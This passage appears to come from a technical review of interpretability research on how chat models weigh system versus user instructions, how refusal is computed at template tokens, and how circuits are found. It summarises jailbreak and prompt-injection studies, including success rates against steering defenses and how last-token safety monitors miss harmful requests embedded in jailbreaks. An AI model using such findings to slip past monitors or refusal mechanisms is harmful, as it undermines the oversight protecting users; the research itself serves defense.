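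The improved model still relied on distance from the start of the input. Wang and colleagues inserted harmless general sentences, such as "You are an AI assistant", before the key instruction in the system prompt. In a test where the user message tried to dictate the first word of the reply, accuracy fell from 100% to below 50% after the first insertions, then declined slowly as they added more. The same sentences lowered accuracy much less when placed after the key instruction, so the added length was not the main problem.

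However, the inserted sentences were themselves instructions and might have competed with the key instruction. Wang and colleagues ran two further tests to isolate the effect of distance. In one, they inserted empty tokens, such as line breaks, before the key instruction. In the other, they left the text unchanged and shifted the position IDs of the key instruction away from the opening tokens. In both tests, the model gradually stopped treating the key instruction as an instruction as the distance grew.

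Shifting the position IDs gives cleaner evidence because it keeps the words and the number of tokens the same. The model uses RoPE, so if all the later tokens moved along with the key instruction, only the distances back to the opening tokens changed. Attention sinks usually form at those opening tokens. Wang and colleagues suspect that sinks make it easy for a model to recognize the start of a text, but they did not test this.

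The fine-tuning changed only the query and key matrices, so it could alter which tokens heads attended to, but not directly what they copied from those tokens. Training more of the network might help the model make better use of the role tokens.

### A gap in the position IDs

Wang and colleagues' remedy was to number the user's tokens as if they came much later. If the last system token has position ID $k$, the first user token gets $k + 1 + d$ instead of $k + 1$. With $d = 512$, a system token at position 5 and a user token at position 12 are 519 positions apart instead of 7. Distances within each message stay the same, so word order remains as clear as before. The model learns what the gap means during fine-tuning.

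The gap raised results on three of the four test sets in the table and lowered them on one. It also raised Gemma 2 9B's results from 70% to 92% on TensorTrust Extraction and from 37% to 50% on TensorTrust Hijacking. Training the embeddings of the tokens that mark each role helped much less, and in Llama it changed no result by more than three points.

The measured downsides were small. On ordinary password checks, Llama's accuracy was 98% after normal fine-tuning and 96% to 97% with a gap, while Gemma's stayed at 100%. Answers to general requests did not move further from those of the original models. But the software that runs the model has to apply the same gap every time, and the method does not work for models without position IDs, such as Kimi K3.

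Data augmentation, which adds training examples that contradict a shortcut, worked better than the gap at keeping models from identifying roles by task. Llama scored 96% on TensorTrust Extraction with swapped examples, compared with 62% with the gap. The gap did better against reliance on distance. Training examples with general sentences before the key instruction reduced this reliance, but models with both the swapped examples and a gap resisted the insertions better in every test. Wang and colleagues argue that augmentation only fixes shortcuts that someone has already found.

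The gap makes position a more dependable sign of role, because software sets the gap and a user cannot type one. But it does not really teach a model to rely on the role tokens. A conversation with several system messages or tool results would also need a rule for where each gap goes.

### The same order with a different role

Another way to separate the cues is to keep the order of two instructions and change only their roles. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, using 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as replying in JSON or in plain prose. They measured how often models followed the earlier instruction when it was a system message and the later one was a user message, then subtracted how often models followed it when both were in one user message. A positive difference means the system role made models more likely to follow the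 instruction.

The difference was +45 percentage points for Gemma-4-31B, +20 for gpt-oss-20b and +19 for the small Gemma-4-E4B. It was −15 for Qwen2.5-7B and −26 and −29 for two Llama models, so all three followed the earlier instruction less often when it had the system label. For Gemma-3-27B, the difference was +2. This model serves as a check on the method because its chat template has no system role and puts system text into the user's turn.

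The negative results could arise because Llama gives low priority to text with the system label, or because training taught it to focus on the user's message. Moving the earlier instruction to the system prompt leaves the later one as the only instruction in that message.

Roles can affect a model's performance even when instructions don't conflict. In *IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), Llama-3.1-70B scored 92.3% when a single user message contained all the instructions and 78.8% when the same instructions were divided among roles. GPT-4o's score barely changed, from 91.9% to 91.0%. When the instructions conflicted, Llama's score fell to 14.0% and GPT-4o's to 70.0%. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) notes that model families mark the same role with different token sequences, which is another reason not to expect one family's results to hold for another.

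Inside a model, the signal for "system text" can depend more on position than on the label. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained linear probes to tell roles apart using identical passages inside different role tags. The probes' system score fell steadily as a token's position increased, and inserting system tags did not change it. Ye and colleagues suggest this as an explanation of why long system prompts lose priority. The decline resembles the behavior of Wang and colleagues' models, but the probe results don't establish that the model uses this signal to decide what to obey.

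Balp-Straffon and colleagues also used probes, to predict which of two conflicting instructions a model would follow. At the last token of the prompt, the best probe was right 97% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B, even though that model followed the system prompt in only 10% of conflicts. A classifier given only the instructions' identity, their order and the prompts' style reached 80%, so the internal vectors added 17 percentage points.

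In Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b, probes trained at the end of the system prompt worked well there but did no better than chance at other positions. The causal mask helps explain this. At the end of the system prompt, the model has not yet processed the user's instruction, so the conflict between the two instructions can affect only later positions. A probe at the end of the system prompt can therefore rely only on some system instructions winning more often than others.

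### How much a system prompt changes each layer

In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) measured the effect of system prompts layer by layer in 17 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They wrote four prompts in each of five categories and compared the vectors for 100 general queries with and without each prompt.

Their measure was centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how the tokens' vectors are arranged relative to one another. Let $X$ contain a layer's vectors without the system prompt, with one row per token, and $Y$ the vectors with it. After subtracting the average row from each matrix,

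$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A value of 1 means that the arrangement is the same apart from a rotation or a change of overall size.

Take four tokens at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). If a prompt stretches the second coordinate by 20%, CKA is 0.98, and if it doubles that coordinate, CKA is 0.86. Usama and Chang counted a layer as changed when CKA fell below 0.95, which in this example takes a stretch of about 41%. For the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters, the average share of changed layers was:

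| Category | Example | Layers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | Respond as a Shakespearean actor | 50.3% |
| Format | Respond only in bullet points | 44.5% |
| Domain | You are a cardiologist | 26.2% |
| Safety | Refuse requests related to violence | 7.3% |
| Minimal | You are an AI | 4.9% |

Persona and format prompts changed many middle layers, while safety prompts changed barely more than minimal prompts did. Length does not explain this difference, since safety prompts were slightly longer on average (15.0 tokens) than persona prompts (13.8). The share of layers changed ranged from 3.6% in Qwen-2.5-1.5B to 68.8% in OLMo-2-7B. The steepest drop in CKA came almost at the start of Mistral-7B but near the end of Gemma 2 and OLMo 2.

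A linear probe identified the prompt's category at every layer, with an average accuracy of 97.8%. Usama and Chang conclude that models register safety prompts without acting on them deeply. Their choice of queries weakens this conclusion. A persona or a format applies to every reply, but an instruction to refuse violent requests has little effect on the answer to an ordinary factual question. The models may have changed little because the queries did not call for the safety behavior.

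CKA can also miss a real effect, because subtracting the average row removes any vector that a prompt adds equally to all tokens. In the four-token example, adding (5, 5) to every token leaves CKA at exactly 1. A safety prompt could work this way, especially if refusal depends on a single direction in the residual stream.

The same limitation affects the comparison of safety prompts with the instruction "You have no restrictions." Their layer-by-layer CKA profiles had an average correlation of 0.997, which Usama and Chang interpret as evidence of identical pathways. But they compared each prompted run only with the run that had no prompt. Two prompts that pushed the vectors equally far in opposite directions could have nearly the same profile.

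Usama and Chang also found that models with more changed layers gave more varied replies across the 20 prompts (Spearman rank correlation 0.761). They measured variety by how little the wording of the replies overlapped. Each data point is a model, so the result does not show that a given model best follows the prompts with deeper effects.

The experiment used activation patching to test whether the layers most changed by the system prompt affected the output. With the system prompt present, it replaced the values in the five most-changed layers with values from the run without it, then did the same for the five least-changed layers. The outcome was the share of output lines that looked like code, on ten programming requests per model. Patching the most-changed layers had a larger effect in 16 of 17 models. In the three largest models, it shifted the share by more than 0.42, compared with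 less than 0.03 for the least-changed layers.

This comparison is partly circular, because replacing values with nearly identical ones can hardly change the output. It confirms that the differences in the changed layers affect formatting, but it does not test safety behavior or identify the heads or token positions involved. All 20 prompts were in the system slot, so the study doesn't show how the affected layers would change if a prompt were moved.

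### Instructions and worked examples

A prompt can specify the same task with an instruction or with examples. To get a model to answer "Cairo" when given "Egypt", a user can ask for the capital of each country or list Japan with Tokyo and Chile with Santiago. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) used about 50 simple tasks to test whether models rely on the same attention heads for both forms.

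They recorded each head's average output at the last token of prompts that specified the task. They then patched that output into prompts that did not specify it, such as examples with shuffled answers or unrelated text in place of the instruction, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. The 20 highest-scoring heads for instructions and the 20 for examples had seven in common in Llama-3.2-3B and four in Llama-3.1-8B. The overlap is small but greater than chance, since two random lists of 20 from the 8B model's 1,024 heads would share about 0.4 heads on average.

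The heads' outputs also carried usable information about the task. Summing the average outputs of the top instruction heads and inserting the result about a third of the way through the network raised accuracy on prompts without an instruction from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. Also inserting the corresponding sum from examples usually raised accuracy further, though in some models inserting the same sum twice worked about as well.

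Individual instruction heads had weaker effects than example heads, which suggests that models process instructions using more components. The shared heads tended to be in later layers, where their outputs for instructions and examples were also more similar. This resembles the Gaperon triggers, where late heads that help select the output language are also used for ordinary text. A researcher who uses worked examples to find the heads for a behavior could therefore miss most of the heads that matter when the behavior is specified in a system prompt.

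### Attention to the system prompt

Researchers often try to explain compliance with a system prompt by how much attention the prompt receives. In *HIPO*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained models to be as useful to the user as possible while keeping their compliance with the system prompt above a threshold. On conflicting prompts, Qwen3-1.7B's compliance score rose from 0.56 to 0.70 and its usefulness score from 0.26 to 0.47. At the last token of the prompt, the share of attention on the system prompt rose only from 82.2% to 82.7%, while the share on the user's message fell from 9.9% to 9.5%.

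Chen and colleagues caution that attention weights do not prove causation. They measured only the heads in each layer that attend furthest back, which biases the measurement toward the system prompt. If the count included the first token of the input, much of the 82% may come from an attention sink. They also tested Split-Softmax, an earlier method that directly increases attention to the system prompt. Qwen's compliance on conflicting prompts barely changed, at 0.57.

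Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, took value vectors into account as well. They calculated the contribution of each token $t$ to the logit of the first output token $y$ through a given head:

$$c_t = a_t\,(v_t W_O) \cdot r_y$$

Here $a_t$ is the attention weight, and $r_y$ is the vector that converts the residual stream into the logit for $y$. In the heads where the user's instruction contributed more than the system's, they multiplied the system instruction's value vectors by 3.5 and the user's by 0.25. Llama-3.1-8B then followed the system instruction in 83.5% of simple conflicts, up from 6.8%.

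This is causal evidence that the instructions' value vectors help determine which instruction the model follows. It is weaker evidence about particular heads, because applying the edit to every head gave 83.9%, although it also made repetitive output 14 times as common. Adding an instruction to always follow the system's constraint barely changed the pattern of contributions across heads and raised compliance to at most 32% in any model.

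The edit does not depend on role either. When both instructions were in the user's message, Zeng and colleagues could use it to weaken whichever they chose. In an earlier study, *Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025), steering vectors likewise strengthened instruction following regardless of role.

These methods also point to different layers. *Diagnose, Localize, Align* (2025) compared attention patterns with and without a conflict and found the largest differences around layers 18 to 22 of Llama-3.1-8B. In the same model, Balp-Straffon and colleagues' most accurate probe was at layer 26. The steering that worked, at layer 12, raised compliance on four kinds of conflict from 13% to 53%, while steering along the direction that best separated the outcomes at that layer reached only 16%. A layer where the outcome is easy to read is therefore not necessarily a good place to change it.

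### How system prompts fade in long conversations

Models follow instructions less reliably as a conversation continues. *SEQUOR* (2026) tested models over 50 turns and found that accuracy declined steadily even when they had only a single instruction from the first turn. Accuracy fell by up to 12% in three of the test conditions but remained fairly high at the end. Models did worse when new instructions arrived over time than when they received all of them at once.

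This effect of position differs from the one Wang and colleagues found. The system prompt stays at the same position throughout a conversation, and the causal mask keeps its vectors identical at turn 1 and turn 50. Any difference between turns must come from the tokens after it, through how they retrieve the instruction or what else they contribute.

*Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) proposes several causes. One is dilution, where useful text receives a smaller share of attention as the conversation grows. Another is interference from earlier mistakes, which stay in the conversation and can influence later replies.

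The same study stored standing instructions separately from the rest of the conversation. Removing that store lowered the adherence score from 8.18 to 1.95. The remaining system selected past messages by topic and may have left the instruction out, so the drop does not necessarily show that attention had faded.

An experiment in *DIAL* (2026) suggests that fading attention to the instruction explains only part of the decline. The method steers the model at every token, so the steering does not get farther away as the conversation grows. Its effect was still weaker in turns 2 to 10 than on the same requests asked alone. Something else in the longer context must contribute, perhaps the model's own earlier replies. Training on long contexts reduced the decline. With the instruction restated in every turn, combining prompting with steering worked best.

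### Separating position from role and content

Shifting the position IDs gives the strongest evidence that position matters, because the text and role labels stayed the same. But the effect appeared after fine-tuning on short system prompts that began with the key instruction, so it may reflect the training data more than the transformer design. Other models probably have a similar, perhaps weaker, tendency, since the system score also fell in Ye and colleagues' probes. The fading of a system prompt's influence over a conversation also involves position, but it combines distance from the reply with more competing text and the influence of earlier replies.

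Balp-Straffon and colleagues kept the order of the instructions fixed, so the effect they found comes from role itself. Its direction depends on the model, since a label that strengthens an instruction in Gemma-4-31B weakens it in Llama-3.1-8B. Persona and safety prompts all had the same role and position, so the difference between them comes from content. Content is also probably why instructions and worked examples rely on different attention heads.

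Researchers have not yet separated the effects of a system instruction's role and position on the attention heads that carry it out. Davidson and colleagues identified individual heads but did not vary the instruction's position, while Wang and colleagues varied its distance from the start but measured only the model's output.

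## Refusal and the tokens just before the reply

Refusal is a conditional behavior triggered by a harmful request, which can appear anywhere in a prompt. Yet many chat models compute the decision to refuse largely in a fixed place, at the few formatting tokens that the chat template puts just before the reply.

### How refusal depends on the template region

In February 2025, Leong and colleagues examined this dependence in six chat models with 2 to 9 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one with the same number of tokens, so the two prompts lined up for patching.

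For each attention head $h$ in layer $l$, they added up the attention that the last token of the prompt gave to a region $R$, which was either the user's instruction or the template. They averaged this total over all requests of each kind and took the difference:

$$\delta_R^{l,h} = \bar a_R^{l,h}(\text{harmful}) - \bar a_R^{l,h}(\text{harmless})$$

A head that gives the template 20% of its attention on harmless requests and 35% on harmful ones has a shift of +15 points. Most of the large shifts were toward the template and away from the instruction. For example, one head in Llama-3-8B attended to the noun "tea" in a harmless request but to the template's "assistant" token in a harmful one.

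Attention to a formatting token can also mean that a head is idle, so Leong and colleagues used patching. They scored the model's decision using final-layer vectors at the last token. The score measures how far a new vector points in the direction given by the difference between the average vectors for harmless and harmful requests. It separated the two kinds of request with 98.7% accuracy.

They then ran the model on a harmful request and replaced the value vectors from either the instruction or the template with those from the matching harmless request. They started with the most important heads and gradually added more. Replacing the template's values in a few heads changed the score substantially. Replacing the instruction's values changed it little, and in most models a wide gap remained however many heads they included.

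This comparison shows which tokens the last position reads directly. The template tokens had already attended to the harmful request, and replacing the instruction's values did not change the information they had gathered. The information originates in the request, but most of it reaches the last token through the template tokens, which act as a relay. This is one possible route for the signal from a distant trigger.

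Jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusal, disturb the harmfulness signals in this region. Leong and colleagues therefore tried to make refusal depend less on it. They found that probes from the middle layers at the end of the template could also recognize harmful text in a reply, and that they remained accurate over its first 50 tokens. They used such a probe, with direction $d$, to check each new token as the model wrote:

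$$x_i^l \leftarrow \begin{cases} x_i^l + \alpha d & \text{if } x_i^l \cdot d > \lambda \\ x_i^l & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Adding a fixed vector to the residual stream in this way is called steering. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the steering, and $\lambda$ is the threshold above which the text counts as harmful. The vector strengthens the harmfulness signal, which causes the model to refuse even after it has begun to answer.

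Leong and colleagues tested the method against three types of jailbreak. In Gemma-2-9B, the success rates fell from 89.3% to 0%, from 62.3% to 5.7%, and from 94.3% to 11.9%. In Llama-3-8B, one type had never worked, and the success rates of the other two fell from 29.6% to 3.1% and from 56.6% to 16.2%. These figures do not measure how often the method interrupts harmless replies. Leong and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept because it does not change the model's weights, and so does not change the model's reliance on the template.

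### Recognizing harm and deciding to refuse

The patching experiment compared harmful requests, which the models usually refuse, with harmless ones, which they usually answer. Its score therefore can't show whether the last token represents the harm or the refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, from July 2025, separated the two by using harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused.

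The researchers calculated the average vector for harmful requests that the model refused, $\mu_{\text{refused}}$, and for harmless requests that it answered, $\mu_{\text{answered}}$. They then compared each mistaken case with both averages. One version of the comparison uses cosine similarity:

$$s(x) = \cos(x, \mu_{\text{refused}}) - \cos(x, \mu_{\text{answered}})$$

If the vector represents harmfulness, a harmful request that the model answers should have a positive score, and a harmless request that it refuses should have a negative one. If the vector represents refusal, the signs are reversed. At the last token of the instruction, both kinds of mistake clustered by whether the request was harmful, but at the last token of the prompt they clustered by whether the model refused.

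The researchers also tested the other template tokens and the tokens just before them. The last token of the instruction was the only position where both kinds of mistake grouped by harmfulness in every model, so a probe placed even one token away could give a different result.

Clustering alone doesn't rule out that the vectors at the last token of the prompt still represent harmfulness, and that the model might just misjudge some requests there. Steering can test this. The researchers took a harmfulness direction from the end of the instruction and a refusal direction from the end of the prompt. In Llama 2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Adding either one made the model refuse harmless requests.

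To tell the harmfulness and refusal directions apart, the researchers appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, and the model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a request to make a cake, the model normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". The researchers concluded that only the harmfulness direction changes the model's judgment.

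The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. "No" is both the judgment that the cake is harmless and a typical way to begin a refusal, so the answer could stay "No" under the refusal direction whether or not the judgment changed. With a harmful request, adding the refusal direction changed "Certainly" to "No", so it seems to promote refusal words regardless of what they mean in context. In a LessWrong discussion of the work, a reader objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that "refusal direction" describes the vector's function, and that it seems to work shallowly, by eliciting refusal words.

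Latent Guard is a detector that classifies requests by the harmfulness signal in the model's own vectors. On Qwen2, it correctly classified 75% of jailbreaks that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe text. Across the types of jailbreak tested, its performance was comparable to or better than Llama Guard's. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests left the harmfulness signal largely unchanged.

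Later work gives reason for caution about such signals. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) measured a harmfulness direction at the last token of the instruction in 75 training runs. In 71 of them, the identity of that token, such as a full stop or a particular word, explained the readings. After correction for the ending, models trained in the same way still agreed on which requests scored higher (mean correlation 0.74), so some signal remained.

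Probes can also pick up on individual words instead of harmfulness. *harmfulness directions in olmo* reports that probes reached an AUC of about 0.9 or higher even at the earliest training checkpoints, when the model had learned almost nothing, probably because a few telltale words were enough to separate the requests. Harmless requests that a model refuses are a useful check because they often contain alarming words. At the end of the instruction, they still grouped with the other harmless requests.

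### What a search at one position can miss

If a model recognizes a condition at one token and acts on it at another, searching only one of those tokens may reveal only half of the mechanism. Research from 2026 found that the two halves can also involve different components and layers.

Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, compared 18 base models with their chat versions. They trained probes for harmfulness on the output of each attention layer and MLP. For refusal, they calculated the logits that the vector $x$ would produce if the model stopped at that point, and compared a set $\mathcal{R}$ of refusal words with a set $\mathcal{C}$ of compliance words:

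$$\text{RES}(x) = \log \sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} e^{z_r(x)} - \log \sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} e^{z_c(x)}$$

Here $z_r(x)$ is the logit for word $r$. A component "writes" refusal if adding its output raises this score, and it does so selectively if the score rises more for harmful requests than for harmless ones.

Harmfulness was easier to read from attention than from MLPs in all 36 models, especially in early layers. In all 18 chat models, MLPs contributed more to selective refusal than attention, and the largest contributions came near the end of the network. Weng and colleagues shifted the final refusal score by altering early attention outputs, but restoring the later MLPs' original outputs removed much of that shift. This sequence resembles that of the French trigger in Gaperon, where early heads gather the signal and the last MLP strongly affects the choice of French words.

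Training a base model to chat did not systematically improve the probes for harmfulness. But in every pair of base and chat models, it increased refusal writing by MLPs, and the median share of positive writing in the last quarter of the layers rose from 23% to 64%. The score probably favors layers near the output because it translates each vector directly into words. It could miss an earlier MLP that helps prepare a refusal without yet making refusal words more likely.

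The token where the decision forms may also be a poor place to look for its causes. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, measured how varied the vectors are at a template token just before the reply. The measure was the participation ratio, which can be calculated from the variances $\lambda_k$ along the independent directions of variation:

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_k \lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}$$

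If ten directions vary equally and the rest not at all, the ratio is 10. At this token, it was between 8.6 and 14.7 in four models. At tokens in the text itself, it was above 33 in the three models for which Reblitz-Richardson gives a comparison. Some narrowing is unsurprising, because a template token enters the network as the same vector in every chat. But the narrowing makes negative results at this token unreliable. In OLMo-3, even directions known to represent moral content were indistinguishable from chance there, so the same result for another concept would not show that the model lacks that concept.

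Safety monitors that read only the last token can fail for the same reason. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) trained probes at that position in three models. The probes detected about 95% of plain harmful requests, but only 64% to 87% of the same requests inside jailbreak prompts. Doda could locate the original request in 279 of the prompts that the probes missed, and in all 279 the same probe detected harm at the request's own tokens.

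That result sounds stronger than it is, because the probe also gives high readings at some tokens of harmless prompts. Taking the highest reading anywhere in the prompt flagged every jailbreak, but also every prompt in a set of harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. A simple statistical model of how the vectors change from token to token did much better:

| Model | Jailbreaks detected: last token | Jailbreaks detected: sequence | Harmless prompts flagged: last token | Harmless prompts flagged: sequence |
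|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 98.1% | 23.0% | 9.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 86.9% | 97.0% | 32.5% | 15.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 63.6% | 97.0% | 36.0% | 6.0% |

The useful evidence was therefore spread across the message, and its order mattered. Weng and colleagues likewise found that combining a recognition score with a refusal-writing score worked better than either alone for deciding when a model needs a safety reminder. *HARC* (2026) instead fine-tunes the model to link its harmfulness and refusal directions in both the prompt and the response.

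### Long prompts and conversations

The template region stays at the end of the input as a conversation grows, but the harmful content may be many turns back or spread over several messages. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) studied three chat models on conversations where the harmful content was spread over several messages. At the end of each user message, they measured how well a harmfulness direction separated harmful conversations from benign ones.

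The separation improved in later turns and was greatest in the middle and late layers. Husieva and Alvarez acknowledge that later messages may have been more openly harmful, which could explain the improvement. But removing the earlier turns generally weakened the separation, so the vector at the end of a message also reflects the turns before it. Merging the conversation into one long message generally weakened the separation too, which suggests that turn boundaries contribute to it.

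The harmfulness direction was only weakly aligned with a direction based on whether the model eventually complied. This fits the separation found in single requests, although compliance is an indirect measure of refusal. The study did not test which vectors cause the model's response.

A smaller test comes from *ALTSTEER* (2026), which describes a method that steers a model only when a refusal signal at the last token passes a threshold. The signal passed it for 93.0% of harmful requests on their own and 89.5% when a benign question and answer on a related topic came first. The last token thus remained informative, though adding only one exchange makes this a mild test.

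Changes in refusal rates are harder to interpret on much longer inputs. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) tested AI agents with up to 200,000 tokens of padding and found that their performance deteriorated markedly from about 100,000 tokens. Beyond that length, a change in how often an agent refuses could reflect a general breakdown instead of a change in the refusal mechanism. A more informative experiment, which none of the studies discussed here ran, would place the same harmful request at the start, middle and end of a long harmless document, at lengths the model handles well, and patch the template region each time.

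### Models that reason before answering

A reasoning model writes out its reasoning between the prompt and the answer, so the decision to refuse could form before, during or after that reasoning.

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) found that a linear probe on the vector at the first reasoning token predicted whether the model would eventually refuse, with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.95 across four open models. The first word alone predicted little, so the probe relied on other information in the vector. Probes on the prompt tokens predicted refusal poorly for most of the prompt and improved sharply near its end.

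To test whether later reasoning changes the outcome, they cut the reasoning off at different points and generated several answers from each. If a share $q$ of those answers are refusals, the remaining uncertainty is

$$4q(1-q)$$

An even split gives 1, and 19 refusals out of 20 give 0.19. The average was already below 0.2 after the first fifth of the reasoning.

A model that commits early may still do so after the prompt, since the first fifth of its reasoning could settle some cases. Turning reasoning on changed the usual outcome for up to 30% of requests, depending on the model and the type of request. Ri and colleagues point out that some of the predictability may also come from requests that leave little room for doubt.

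*First Token Matters* (2026) found that as reasoning begins, the last layers favor words such as "Okay" and suppress words that typically start a refusal, even when the model goes on to refuse. Because the early signal does not take the form of refusal words, searching for them at the end of the prompt would miss a decision that a trained probe might detect.

Weng and colleagues found that MLPs write refusal later, just before the answer. In six Qwen models, they measured how much more refusal the MLPs wrote for harmful requests than for harmless ones, summed over all layers. The difference stayed small a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning, then jumped to a median of 16.76 just before the answer. With reasoning turned off, it was 13.94 at the same point. Harmfulness could still be read throughout the reasoning, though less clearly than at either end.

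These results are consistent if the model forms a strong leaning near the end of the prompt and turns it into a refusal only when the answer begins. The reasoning in between can still affect whether the model refuses. *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) studied one model and found that refusal depended jointly on the model's internal vectors and the reasoning it had written. Reblitz-Richardson similarly found that GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning could make it refuse or keep it from refusing. In such models, the written reasoning is also part of the mechanism, and patching only the prompt's template tokens would leave it out.

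## Finding the components when the position varies

The patching experiments on Gaperon tested one component or position at a time. Automatic circuit discovery instead scores every connection in a model and keeps the highest-scoring ones as the circuit, a small set of components and connections that accounts for a behavior. Most of these methods give each connection a single score for all token positions, so they can miss a head that matters only at the trigger's position.

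### One score for all tokens

A connection runs from the output of one component to the input of a later one. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, count 80,581 connections in a model with 410 million parameters, even when they count each connection once for all tokens. Patching them one by one is slow. Edge attribution patching instead estimates the effect of every patch from two forward passes and one backward pass. For a connection from component $u$ to component $v$, the score is

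$$g(u \to v) = (z_u^* - z_u) \cdot \nabla_v M$$

Here $z_u$ is the output of $u$ in the clean run and $z_u^*$ is its output in the corrupted run. $M$ measures the behavior, for example as a logit difference, and the gradient $\nabla_v M$ is the rate at which $M$ changes with each entry of $v$'s input. If the two outputs differ by (0.5, −1) and the gradient is (2, −1), the score is 1 + 1 = 2, so the patch should raise the logit difference by about 2. This estimate is linear, so it can be wrong where the model's response is not, as in a softmax when one token already has nearly all the weight. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) recommend a variant that averages the gradient over several points between the two runs, in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*.

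In a 200-token prompt, the connection gets 200 scores, one per token. Most methods add these up and then average the totals over many prompts. Adding them up is convenient because prompts rarely line up. For example, token 12 may be a name in one prompt and a comma in the next. ACDC is a slower method that removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal would change the output too much. It also usually makes one decision per connection for all positions.

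In February 2025, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, showed that adding the scores causes two kinds of error. Three connections in a three-token prompt illustrate both:

| Connection | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Sum | Sum of absolute scores | Largest absolute score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +100 | −60 | −40 | 0 | 200 | 100 |
| B | +100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
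| C | +40 | +40 | +40 | 120 | 120 | 40 |

Connection A has large effects at all three tokens, but they cancel, so the sum ranks it last. Ignoring the signs prevents this cancellation but still overestimates C, whose modest effects add up to more than the single large effect of B. Only the last column ranks B above C.

Haklay and colleagues measured both errors in GPT-2 small on a task called indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary". For each error, they ranked all connections with and without the error and compared the top 1% of each ranking. Cancellation changed 17.1% of these top connections, and overestimation changed 17.5%. As a control, they applied the same ranking method to different subsets of the data, which changed only 3.9% and 3.6%. In the top 10%, each error changed about 12% of the connections,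 so both errors are worst among the connections that a small circuit would include.

Overestimation is a particular problem for triggers because a head that reads a nine-token phrase may do so at only one or two tokens of a long prompt, while a head that is slightly active throughout adds a little to its score at every token.

### Keeping the positions apart

The method that Haklay and colleagues propose, position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), scores each connection separately at each token. It also scores the connections between tokens, which exist only inside attention heads. For a head at position $i$ that can attend to position $j$, PEAP replaces one of three vectors with its corrupted version: the value at $j$, the key at $j$ or the query at $i$. It recomputes the head's output $o_i$ and applies the same kind of estimate:

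$$g = (o_i^* - o_i) \cdot \nabla_{o_i} M$$

Replacing the value leaves the attention weights alone, so the output changes by

$$o_i^* - o_i = a_{ij}\,(v_j^* - v_j)\,W_O$$

Replacing the key changes how strongly position $i$ attends to $j$, and the softmax spreads the difference over the other tokens. In the earlier three-token softmax example, a corrupted key that lowers the first token's score from 3 to 0 would reduce its share of the attention from 91% to 33%. Replacing the query also changes only the score between $i$ and $j$, because PEAP keeps the clean query for all the other keys. PEAP computes these changes in the head exactly and uses the straight-line estimate only for their effect on the rest of the network.

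The three scores separate effects that a single score for the head would combine. The value score measures the importance of what the head copies from the trigger, the key score measures how much the trigger's own vector contributes to the head attending to it, and the query score measures how much the head depends on the query computed from the current token. RoPE rotates queries and keys but not values, so if distance alone weakens a head's response to an early trigger, the head should attend to the trigger less, while the value vector it could copy stays the same.

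To build a circuit, Haklay and colleagues start from the output at the last token. They repeatedly add the strongest connection into the current circuit, then delete anything with no path back to the input tokens. For a conditional behavior, the resulting circuit would show the paths from the condition position to the decision position.

Such a map needs prompts that line up. Haklay and colleagues handle prompts of different lengths with a schema, which divides every prompt into the same sequence of spans according to their function. In a sentence about how long an event lasted, "war" and "Black Plague" both fill the subject span, though one may be a single token and the other several. The score of a connection between spans $s_1$ and $s_2$ is the sum over all pairs of tokens in them, averaged over the prompts in the dataset $D$:

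$$g(s_1 \to s_2) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D}\; \sum_{j \in s_1,\; i \in s_2} g_x(j \to i)$$

The formula still adds scores within a span, so effects can cancel there too, and each span should cover only tokens with the same role. Language models can write the schemas, and they write better ones when given a mask that marks the tokens to which the studied model is most sensitive. For a task about years, a schema written without the mask put all four digits in one span, while one written with the mask separated the century from the last two digits, as a human-written schema did.

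### Smaller circuits that reproduce the model's answers

Haklay and colleagues judged circuits by size, meaning the number of connections, and by faithfulness. Faithfulness is how well the circuit reproduces the model's behavior when everything outside it carries corrupted or average values. Their soft measure of faithfulness divides the circuit's score by the full model's, so if the logit difference is 3 for the circuit and 4 for the full model, the circuit is 75% faithful. Their hard measure is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model predict the same next token.

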